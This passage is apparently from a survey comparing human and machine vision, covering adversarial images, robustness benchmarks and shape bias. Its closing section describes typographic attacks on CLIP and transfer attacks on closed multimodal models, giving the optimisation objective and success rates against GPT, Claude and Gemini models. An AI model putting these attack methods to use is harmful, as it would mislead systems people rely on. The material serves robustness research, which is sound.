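In another test, neither of the answers people could choose was correct. For example, they saw an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and had to call it a cat or a dog. If the perturbation had no effect, they would choose "dog" half the time. In all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the perturbation was designed to suggest more than half the time, so it pushed them towards a particular answer rather than only degrading the picture.

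With unlimited time, people generally gave the right label. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may correct the first impression. They also said that people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable to a different attack, one that can't be built using networks without such feedback. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In a later version with cats and dogs and no time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues still found an error rate of 13.5% with the attack, compared with 8.9% with the control. They thought the large perturbations might be hiding useful parts of the animal.

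### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had named each picture, sometimes with surprising results, and gave them as long as they liked to guess its answer. The first of their eight experiments used 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. For each pattern, people chose between the network's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

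Other experiments used images resembling television static, altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer renderings of objects like Athalye's turtle. In one, the researchers dropped the guessing game, offered all 48 labels and asked, "What is this?" In every experiment, more than 80% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition could be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images.

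Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure hides how often people disagreed with the machine. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, and anyone with more than one counted as agreeing, even with two matches and 46 misses. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By that method, about 45% of people guessing at random would have counted as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues used the original data to calculate the average share of images on which people chose the network's label.

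| Images and number of choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, random second label (2) | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, network's second choice (2) | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, guess the machine's label (48) | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns, "What is this?" (48) | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static (8) | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
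| Altered digits (9) | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch (2) | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects (2) | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels picked the network's label for even half the images. A few patterns accounted for much of the agreement, including one that looked like a chain-link fence.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, people chose among four labels for ten of the evolved patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels instead shared some visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, these alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network, by contrast, had picked its labels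 from a thousand classes with more than 99% confidence. The researchers also generated new static images that fooled AlexNet or another ImageNet network, and people matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance.

The researchers chose the tempting labels by eye, so the near-chance score depends on their choices, just as the higher scores depended on easy alternatives. Both sets of results suggest that people notice some of the colours and shapes that drive the network's answer, but can rarely identify the class from them. A person who matches a golden blob with "bagel" is not making a mistake. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to *be* a dog, and that a classifier cannot express that difference.

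### Small changes and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations and set no time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with pixel values changed by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. In one experiment the photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Since an omelette looks like neither, a very faint cue can decide the answer.

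Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments with such pairs. They chose the copy the networks predicted roughly 53 to 57 percent of the time. Changing the question from "cat" to "truck" changed which copy they preferred, so they weren't just choosing the clearer picture.

Even changes of two steps had a measurable effect on people, who chose the copy that the attack favoured on 52% of trials. A network that wasn't used to build the attack chose that copy on 85.3%. Assuming that people and the network chose at random whenever the perturbation didn't determine their choice, it determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

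The attacks shifted people's preferences, but people made relatively few errors when they had to classify single attacked images, even with changes of 16 steps. Changes a quarter of that size reduce an ordinary ImageNet network to zero robust accuracy. The preference experiment shows that people can detect traces of the attacker's class when nothing else guides their answer. This fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain patterns that are truly associated with the class, but it is not evidence that people normally rely on those patterns.

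People tended to prefer images perturbed with transformer networks, which compare distant parts of a picture directly, over images perturbed with convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels first. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use such faint effects on a large scale, for instance to make a politician's photograph seem more trustworthy. Their experiments used only images of objects and animals, so this remains a conjecture.

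### Robust networks as guides

Perturbations built with adversarially trained networks affect people much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, started from ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal. They used networks to search for changes within an ℓ2 limit of 30, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That limit is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, and random noise of that size doesn't stop people recognising an object. People recruited online saw each altered image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine labels.

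Changes designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When a robust network guided the changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers altered a picture towards a chosen animal, people reported that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the chosen animal, within the same limit, had no measurable effect.

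Changes about half as large disrupted the robust networks' answers as often as people's. This held even when the researchers tested a network trained separately from the one that had guided the search. The gap between people and an ordinary network was far larger. People's answers varied little with viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect of the altered images did not depend on very short flashes.

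"Small" is used loosely here. An ℓ2 change of 30, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, alters each by about 20 steps out of 255, five times the usual ImageNet limit. And when most people report a new animal, they aren't clearly wrong. The search may have made the dog look enough like a frog for "frog" to be a reasonable answer, as happened in some of the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues ruled invalid. Elsayed and colleagues had already noted that showing people are fooled without time pressure requires a better standard of truth than human labels.

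The experiment shows that people's answers can change with smaller alterations to an image than researchers had assumed. It gives only a lower limit on human sensitivity, because the search used an imperfect stand-in for human vision, and a better one might reveal even smaller alterations that change people's answers.

### What counts as a fair comparison

Much of the disagreement over these experiments is about test conditions. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrowed the distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does in a particular test, from linguistics and developmental psychology. A system can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because a superficial constraint keeps it from showing what it knows. Firestone argues that researchers should equate these constraints for people and machines before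 drawing conclusions about how the two see.

Eyesight is one such constraint. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person looks at a screen through an imperfect eye. Elsayed's blurring layer gave the networks a similar limit. Zhou and Firestone point out that some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor, so people's lack of response to them reveals little about how people recognise objects. The range of permitted answers is another constraint. A classifier must choose one of its classes, while a person can normally call a pattern meaningless. Zhou and Firestone limited people in a similar way by having them choose from lists of labels.

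Dujmović and colleagues accept that acuity differs but doubt that it explains most of the gap. A network may also fail when colour or pose changes in a way anyone can see. Researchers may also be biased in how they read the results. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use a case study to show how taking human vision as the reference point can distort conclusions about a machine.

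Firestone's distinction is useful only if researchers can name the constraint and show that removing it changes the result. Otherwise, people could use it to excuse any failure. The distinction matters more to the science of vision than to security, since a car that misreads a stop sign is dangerous whether the cause is deep or superficial.

### Images that divide robust networks

Robust networks can succeed as guides without seeing much as people do, because a network can share some of people's sensitivities and still draw the boundaries between classes in different places. In 2020, Tal Golan and colleagues devised a more demanding test using what they called controversial stimuli. A program generates an image that two models classify differently, both with high confidence. People then say what they see, and at least one of the models must disagree with them.

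When a robust network and an ordinary one classified small images of digits and objects differently, people tended to agree with the robust network. When two robust networks disagreed, the images often looked like nothing recognizable, so people's answers gave little information about the boundary between one object and another.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, working with Golan, solved this problem with an image generator trained on ImageNet. Instead of changing pixels, their program adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, which kept the results looking like objects. For networks f₁ and f₂ and two different classes A and B, it searched for an image x that minimises

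−log f₁(A|x) − log f₂(B|x).

If both probabilities are 0.9, the total is about 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is about 2.31, so the search favours images that get a high probability from both networks. The program tried 22 candidates at a time, moved in the direction of the better ones, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds, without using gradients.

The researchers paired four robust ImageNet networks in all six possible ways and used eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships. They kept three images for each combination of networks and classes, 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two networks' labels without a time limit and saying how sure they were. Ten people judged each image.

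Each of the four networks predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority vote of the other nine people who saw the same image predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people labelled the same way, or when people said they were certain.

The four networks' scores had to average about 50% whatever people chose, because the two networks compared on each image give opposite answers and each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. A network that saw the images as people do could still have scored about 86%, leaving the other three with an average of about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulated participants that such a score was possible, but none of the four networks stood out. On a finer measure that took confidence into account,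 the two convolutional networks matched people weakly, scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Networks that were not used to make the images disagreed with people less. Seventeen other robust models from RobustBench agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. Two of these models agreed with each other only about as often as a model agreed with a person. Much of the disagreement in the main test was therefore specific to the attacked networks, but a gap of 14 points remained for models that were not targeted.

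The researchers chose the images to make models disagree, so these percentages don't estimate how often robust networks and people disagree about everyday photographs. All 21 networks were robust, so the study also can't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to people than ordinary training would have. Among the 17, networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree more with people, but all came from the top of the leaderboard, and such a link is hard to detect in a narrow range of scores.

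The findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training doesn't directly train a classifier to handle images far from the training photographs, and the generated pictures could be far from any photograph. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what images of each class look like as a whole. Such classifiers had matched people better on the small images tested in 2020.

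There may also be images that one person sees differently from everyone else. Nobody can search for these as efficiently as for images that fool a network, so the study compares networks that were attacked directly with people who were not.

### When the picture changes and the label doesn't

A model can also fail by ignoring a change that matters to people. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual conditions of an attack. The altered image x′ must lie at least a distance ε from the original x, and the model must keep its correct answer:

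‖x′ − x‖₂ > ε and f(x′) = y.

The attacker follows the gradient to keep the loss *low* while moving the picture away from the original. On CIFAR-10, objects turned into coloured noise while the network kept the original label with nearly full confidence. Its accuracy was still 100% at an ℓ2 distance of 16, or about 74 steps per colour value if spread evenly.

Borji had no large human study, so he used a second network as a rough substitute for a person. The attack reduced that network's accuracy to 48.5%, while random noise of the same size reduced it to about 15%, so the attack preserved more of whatever the second network used. A pilot with five people supported a gap between people and the attacked model. Another network's failure is poor evidence of what people can see, especially given Reznik's results, and five people are too few to measure the gap reliably.

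Standard defences didn't help. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy was as easy to attack in this way as the others. That makes sense, since adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer, not to detect that the object has gone. No label is correct for a picture that shows nothing, so confidence near 100% in any label is a fault, one that Nguyen's fooling images had exposed twelve years earlier.

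### Does human likeness bring robustness?

Human-like vision might make a model more robust, even if robustness doesn't guarantee human-like vision. In *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), Linsley, Feng and colleagues measured the smallest change that fooled each of 283 models, and whether that change fell on the parts of an object that people had marked as important for recognising it, such as an animal's face.

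More accurate models needed larger changes to fool them, with a rank correlation of 0.70. By contrast, in the earlier comparison of 18 ImageNet models, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. But the attack here took only three steps, so a stronger one would probably find smaller changes. Attacks on more accurate models were also a poorer match for the parts of the image that people use, with a correlation of −0.53. As ordinary models improved, they apparently became harder to fool without relying more on the parts people use.

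Linsley and colleagues then trained some networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked. Fooling one such network required changes about 61% as large as those needed to fool an adversarially trained network of similar design, and it was 14% more accurate than that network on clean images. This is more direct evidence than a correlation that relying on the same parts of an image as people do can make a network harder to fool, although the exact figure is again uncertain because the attack was weak.

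In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a broader comparison of 144 models, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) found little overall connection between a model's robustness and its scores on 105 tests from Brain-Score. That collection compares models with brain recordings and human behaviour, and also includes ordinary accuracy tests. They measured robustness with AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25/255 to 1/255, because most of the models would have scored close to zero at the usual 4/255.

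At the smallest budget, the average score for human-like behaviour explained about 6% of the differences in robust accuracy, and the average score for similarity to brain recordings explained about 9%. At 1/255, neither link was statistically significant. The analysis excluded seven models with brain-inspired first layers because their gradients were unusable, which suggests that earlier reports may have overstated their robustness.

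Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the averages did. Models that processed texture more as the brain does tended to be more robust, while models that could recognise objects even when their overall structure was broken up tended to be less robust. With 105 tests and three budgets, some links will look strong by chance, so these findings are mainly suggestions for training experiments like Linsley's.

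## 2018 to 2026: blur, noise, odd viewpoints and missing texture

In 2018, networks trained on ImageNet often misclassified images with snow, motion blur or unusual camera angles, even with no attacker involved. Models have since improved much faster on these distribution shifts than on accuracy under attack. They now match or beat people's scores on several of the standard tests, though they often make different mistakes than people do.

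### Three harder versions of ImageNet

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2018 by running ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through a program that damages them. The program applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five strengths, so every image has 75 damaged copies. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares a model with AlexNet, the 2012 network. For each corruption c,

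CE_c = (sum of the model's error rates at the five strengths) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

The mean of the 15 results is called the mean corruption error. A score of 100% equals AlexNet's, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 76.7%. It correctly classified 76% of clean images but about 39% of the damaged ones.

For ObjectNet, released in 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app told each person how to turn the object, where to hold the camera and which room to use, so the set includes chairs lying on their backs and hammers on beds. It has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those, leading classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Part of the drop had little to do with viewpoint, because many of the photographs contained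 other things as well. Ali Borji showed in 2020 that classifiers did considerably better when he cropped the photographs to the object.

ImageNet-A came out in the same year. Hendrycks and other colleagues downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, removed those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked 7,500 clear images by hand from the rest. This is the adversarial filtering described earlier, and it exaggerates the gap. If a network classifies 76 of every 100 photographs correctly, keeping only the other 24 lowers its score to 0% without changing any photograph. A second network with the same overall accuracy would still score 76% on those 24 if its errors were unrelated to the first one's, and 0% if its errors were identical.

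DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, scored about 2%. Networks trained on ImageNet evidently shared most of their mistakes, so the test exposed a real weakness common to them. But the filtering favors later models, because a network with different training makes different mistakes and would score higher on these images even if it were no more accurate overall.

### What larger datasets changed

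The largest jump came in 2021 with CLIP, a dual encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, a conventional network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. The last column gives the scores of Perception Encoder, a larger dual encoder that Meta released in 2025.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP (2021) | Perception Encoder (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
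| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 92.6% |

The newest model scores higher on the two "hard" sets than on ImageNet, partly because those sets have fewer classes to confuse. On ImageNet-C, Google's Noisy Student network cut the mean corruption error to 28.3% in 2019, and Meta's DINOv3 reached 19.6% in 2025. These scores are relative to the errors of AlexNet, which got about 79% of the damaged images wrong, so DINOv3 got roughly 15% wrong.

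Varied training data seems to explain most of this. In 2020, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compared 204 models and found that training methods that helped with artificial corruptions did little for natural shifts, while larger and more diverse datasets sometimes helped. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues tested several possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including its use of captions, and concluded that the main one was the diversity of its training images.

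A web-sized dataset contains blurred photographs, sketches and chairs on their backs, so these test pictures may no longer differ much from what a model trained on one has already seen. In 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings, paintings and other renditions from a set of web pictures and trained CLIP models on the rest. The models did much worse on renditions. Users benefit from the improvement either way, but if it comes from training on similar pictures, it is weaker evidence that the models would cope with a kind of distortion that is rare on the web.

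### The cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed that these networks rely more on surface texture than on overall shape. Researchers had generally assumed that networks recognise objects mainly by shape, as people seem to. The team tested this with pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes some of them: a cat's silhouette filled with cracked grey elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans, and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. People almost always named the shape ("cat", "bear" and "aeroplane"), while four networks leaned towards the texture ("elephant", "can" and "clock").

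Shape bias puts a number on this. It counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of about 96%, and ResNet-50 had one of about 22%. Geirhos's group then retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. Its shape bias rose to 81%, and it also became more accurate on images with most kinds of corruption.

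Larger models trained on more data also showed a stronger shape bias, without repainted training images. In 2023 a Google transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on about four billion images, chose shape 87% of the time. That year Priyank Jaini and colleagues turned Imagen, an image generator, into a classifier by testing which class name best helped it remove noise from a picture. It chose shape 99% of the time. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found that multimodal models often relied more on shape than their own image encoders did, and that rewording the question could move one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%. Part of the bias therefore depends on how the model interprets the question, as it presumably does for people too.

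In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) nevertheless argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks and that more data will not remove it. But ResNet-50 is such a network, and repainting its training images was enough to raise its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Kayyam's position therefore holds only if a network can have a high shape bias without really perceiving shape.

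Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, so it can hide poor recognition. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks were shown flat pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. They classified by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. Their shape bias was therefore 35/62, or 56%, even though they named the shape correctly in only about a third of trials. People told to go by shape were right 87% of the time. The networks received no such instruction, but even their shape and texture answers combined came to only 62%.

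"Shape" can also mean either the bends and corners along a contour or how the parts fit together. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* concluded in 2018 that networks had access to the contour details but did not appear to represent the overall shape. To test this, the same researchers took silhouettes that networks had classified correctly and rearranged the parts. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that scrambling destroys the overall shape but keeps many of the local edges, so a network that still gives the same answer must be using those edges.

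A newer test, from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), uses pairs of images made of the same local pieces, arranged differently to show, for example, two different animals. A model gets credit only if it names both correctly, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Scores varied widely across the 86 models. Recent transformers such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 were among the best, so the 2018 conclusion was too broad to cover them.

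### The same score with different mistakes

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues published the most thorough comparison with people, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people in a laboratory and ran 52 models on the same pictures. The 17 datasets included photographs with low contrast, noise, blur or rotation, as well as sketches, outlines and silhouettes. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

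The best models matched or beat people on most of the datasets. Nearly all of these models were trained on far more than ImageNet's 1.3 million images, in some cases hundreds of millions. People saw each image only briefly, so their scores probably understate what they can do with more time.

Equal scores do not imply similar vision, however, and Geirhos's group also checked whether people and models failed on the same pictures. The measure is error consistency, written κ:

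κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers "agree" on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two observers each get 90 of 100 pictures right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. Now suppose they never fail on the same picture. Both are right on 80 pictures and both are wrong on none, so they agree on 80%, and

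κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11.

If five of each observer's ten errors fall on the same pictures, agreement is 90% and κ is 0.44. If all ten do, κ is 1. Both observers are 90% accurate in all these cases.

In 2021, people's errors overlapped much more with other people's than with any model's. Most of the models made similar errors to one another, even when their training was quite different. CLIP's errors were closer to people's than most models' were, but the gap was still large.

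On one of the tasks, some newer models are now as consistent with people as people are with each other. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models 80 black silhouettes from Geirhos's 2018 experiments, with 16 possible answers, and compared the results with those of the ten people who had taken the original test. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people were on average, but only four of them reached that level of consistency. All four were commercial multimodal models: Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest κ at 0.589, and three versions of GPT-5.

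Claude Opus 4.6 gave people's most common answer on 81% of the silhouettes and the correct answer on 78%, so it reproduced some of people's typical mistakes. This does not look like a steady trend, because the next two versions of the model were slightly more accurate but had κ values of only 0.329 and 0.389. The uncertainty is large with 80 pictures, and κ between pairs of people also ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

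### Silhouettes and the claim that the gap is permanent

In an *iScience* study that made the news in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 deep neural networks. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but removed its usual outline in the picture as a whole.

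No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. When recognition depended on the silhouette alone, every network did worse than people. Because so many designs shared this failure, a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, went further and called the gap "structural, not fixable". The article weakens this claim by listing possible fixes from the study: networks that represent overall shape explicitly, synthetic training images that teach shape before texture, and training that penalises failures on shape-only pictures. Nobody has measured how much these would help, so it is uncertain whether the gap is permanent. The repainted images of 2018 had already shown that changing the training data can make a network rely much more on shape.

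The choice of networks matters just as much. Südostschweiz describes them as image-recognition programs of widely varying design and training. That description fits classifiers and dual encoders, but it does not show that current multimodal models were included. A survey of 200 networks of the older kinds would provide little evidence about the systems that most people now use.

Athreya and Malladi tested 23 commercial multimodal models on silhouettes, and 21 beat the human average of 71.9%. An early test of convolutional networks, on different silhouettes, found about 40% accuracy. The human average again comes from people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The ten people scored between 59% and 84%, and the best model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 85%, so most models were within the human range. The silhouettes had also been public for years and may have been in the models' training data.

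Even ResNet-50 scored 73.8%, though not with its usual classifier. For models that can't answer in words, Athreya and Malladi averaged the network's internal signals for other silhouettes of each class, then chose the class whose average was nearest. The signals evidently carry enough information about outlines to sort silhouettes into 16 groups, but the usual classifier, which was trained on photographs, may make poor use of it. This difference, which is Firestone's distinction between competence and performance, could explain part of the disagreement with the *iScience* study. The larger number of categories and the different pictures could explain the rest. Running current multimodal models on Kato and He's 240 pictures would be a direct test.

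Other work also suggests that networks can make up for this difficulty with more data, but that they need far more of it than a child does. Temple University (2025) reports an experiment in which children aged three to five recognised objects better than the best computer vision models, except for models with more visual experience than any human could have.

Broken outlines are harder still. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reduced pictures of everyday objects to scattered dots or short line segments along their contours and asked 50 people to choose among 12 categories. The pictures were unpublished, so no model could have trained on them. People did better with line segments, which show the direction of the contour, than with dots. Models trained on more images were more likely to show the same difference, and the models that showed it recognised more of the objects.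 *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) compares people with 1,038 networks. Most of the networks scored barely above chance on the highly fragmented pictures, while people's accuracy ranged from roughly 20% to 80%.

Multimodal models had trouble with whole shapes too, at least in early 2025. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked them to pick the panel with the same abstract shape as a reference picture. When both the texture and the orientation changed, every model scored below 80%, while people scored nearly 100%. The models often described the same shape differently after a rotation. These results may look so much worse than those for cats and aeroplanes because abstract shapes, unlike familiar silhouettes, have no names that a language model can use.

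### An illusion that networks do not share

Some researchers want machines to see illusions as people do. Elizaveta Yakubovskaya, Kohitij Kar and colleagues at York University in Canada studied the motion aftereffect in *Current Biology* in 2026. After someone watches steady movement in one direction, a stationary object appears shifted in the opposite direction. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reports that the team produced this illusion in people and recorded from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The position signals there shifted in the same direction as people's reports. "Standard artificial vision networks" showed no shift.

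That result is almost guaranteed for a network that processes one still image at a time. The network retains nothing from the previous image, so the earlier movement can't affect its answer, however good its vision is otherwise. The finding about standard networks doesn't extend to video models, which carry information from one frame to the next.

The illusion also differs from the other gaps because the network locates the object correctly and people do not. Kar's group regards the human error as a by-product of useful adaptation to recent events, and argues that machines meant to work alongside people should share it. This is plausible for a system that has to predict what a person will see, but copying the illusion would make a system worse at measuring where an object is.

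## 2021 to 2026: attacked images and multimodal models

CLIP's gains on odd viewpoints and unusual photographs did not extend to small adversarial perturbations. LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, uses CLIP's image encoder unchanged. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 scores 0% on a test of questions about photographs when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of the full range. Later multimodal models have much larger language models and can reason at length before answering, and researchers have tested whether either helps against such attacks.

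### Written labels

CLIP also had a new weakness, because it had learned to recognize written words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) showed that a word written in a picture could lead CLIP to label the picture by the word rather than the object. In the best-known example, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod. Dollar signs on a picture of a poodle led CLIP to classify it as a piggy bank. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the attack requires "no more technology than pen and paper".

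OpenAI linked the error to units in the network that respond to a concept in any form. One unit responds to pictures of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the printed word "spider". CLIP picks the caption that best fits the image's vector, so a written word can affect the choice as much as the object does. The captions "an apple" and "an iPod" both leave out the note, and CLIP made the error much less often when people worded the captions better.

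A similar preference appears in a version of the Stroop test, in which a colour word is printed in ink of another colour. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to go by the word. In more natural scenes, the result depended on which cue stood out. For example, CLIP went by the colour of a green sign that read "STOP".

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of written labels. It used 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Models had to choose between the object and the word. For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with the writing covered.

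| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (a large version) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

This version of CLIP chose the written word about two times in three, so it did worse than guessing, which would score 50%. Both LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder as the first row, yet the larger one was right far more often. The encoder evidently passes on enough information about the object, and a stronger language model can make better use of it. Training data also matters, since one CLIP design scored from 68% to 92% with the word visible, depending on the pictures and captions it had learned from.

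By 2025 the mistake had therefore become uncommon in the best multimodal models, though Claude Sonnet 4 still lost about eight points to it. Both commercial models in the table are old, so their scores are only a rough guide to current models. The encoders still have the flaw. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which used stickers to attack a household robot that relies on CLIP, describes the flaw as persisting across model sizes.

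Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, traced the flaw to particular attention heads, the parts of the encoder that move information between regions of the image. Weakening or switching off the heads that respond mainly to text made CLIP and several open multimodal models more accurate on pictures with misleading written labels, without retraining. This suits tasks where the writing is irrelevant, but a model that has to read street signs presumably needs those heads.

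### How an attack reaches a closed model

Nobody outside the companies can follow the gradients of GPT or Claude, so outsiders use transfer attacks. The attacker starts with one picture, x, and chooses a target picture, t, of something else. With several open image encoders f₁, f₂ and so on, the attacker then looks for a perturbation that solves

minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: Σₘ D(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t)),

where D measures how far apart two of an encoder's outputs are. If x shows a dog and t a sailing boat, the result still looks like a dog to people, but the open encoders turn it into vectors much like those for the boat. A closed model's language model also works from an encoder's output. If its encoder makes a similar error, the model will describe a boat.

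Separately trained encoders share some features, as classifiers do, and a perturbation that misleads several encoders at once is more likely to exploit these shared features. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that succeeded against GPT-5.4 on about 45% of pictures when it used three open encoders, but on only 6% when it used one. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were about 77% and 23%.

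### Success rates on commercial models

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 pairs of pictures with a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. Each commercial model described the attacked picture and the target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table compares the paper's attack with MPCAttack, the strongest earlier attack on average.

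| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 71.3% | 81.2% |

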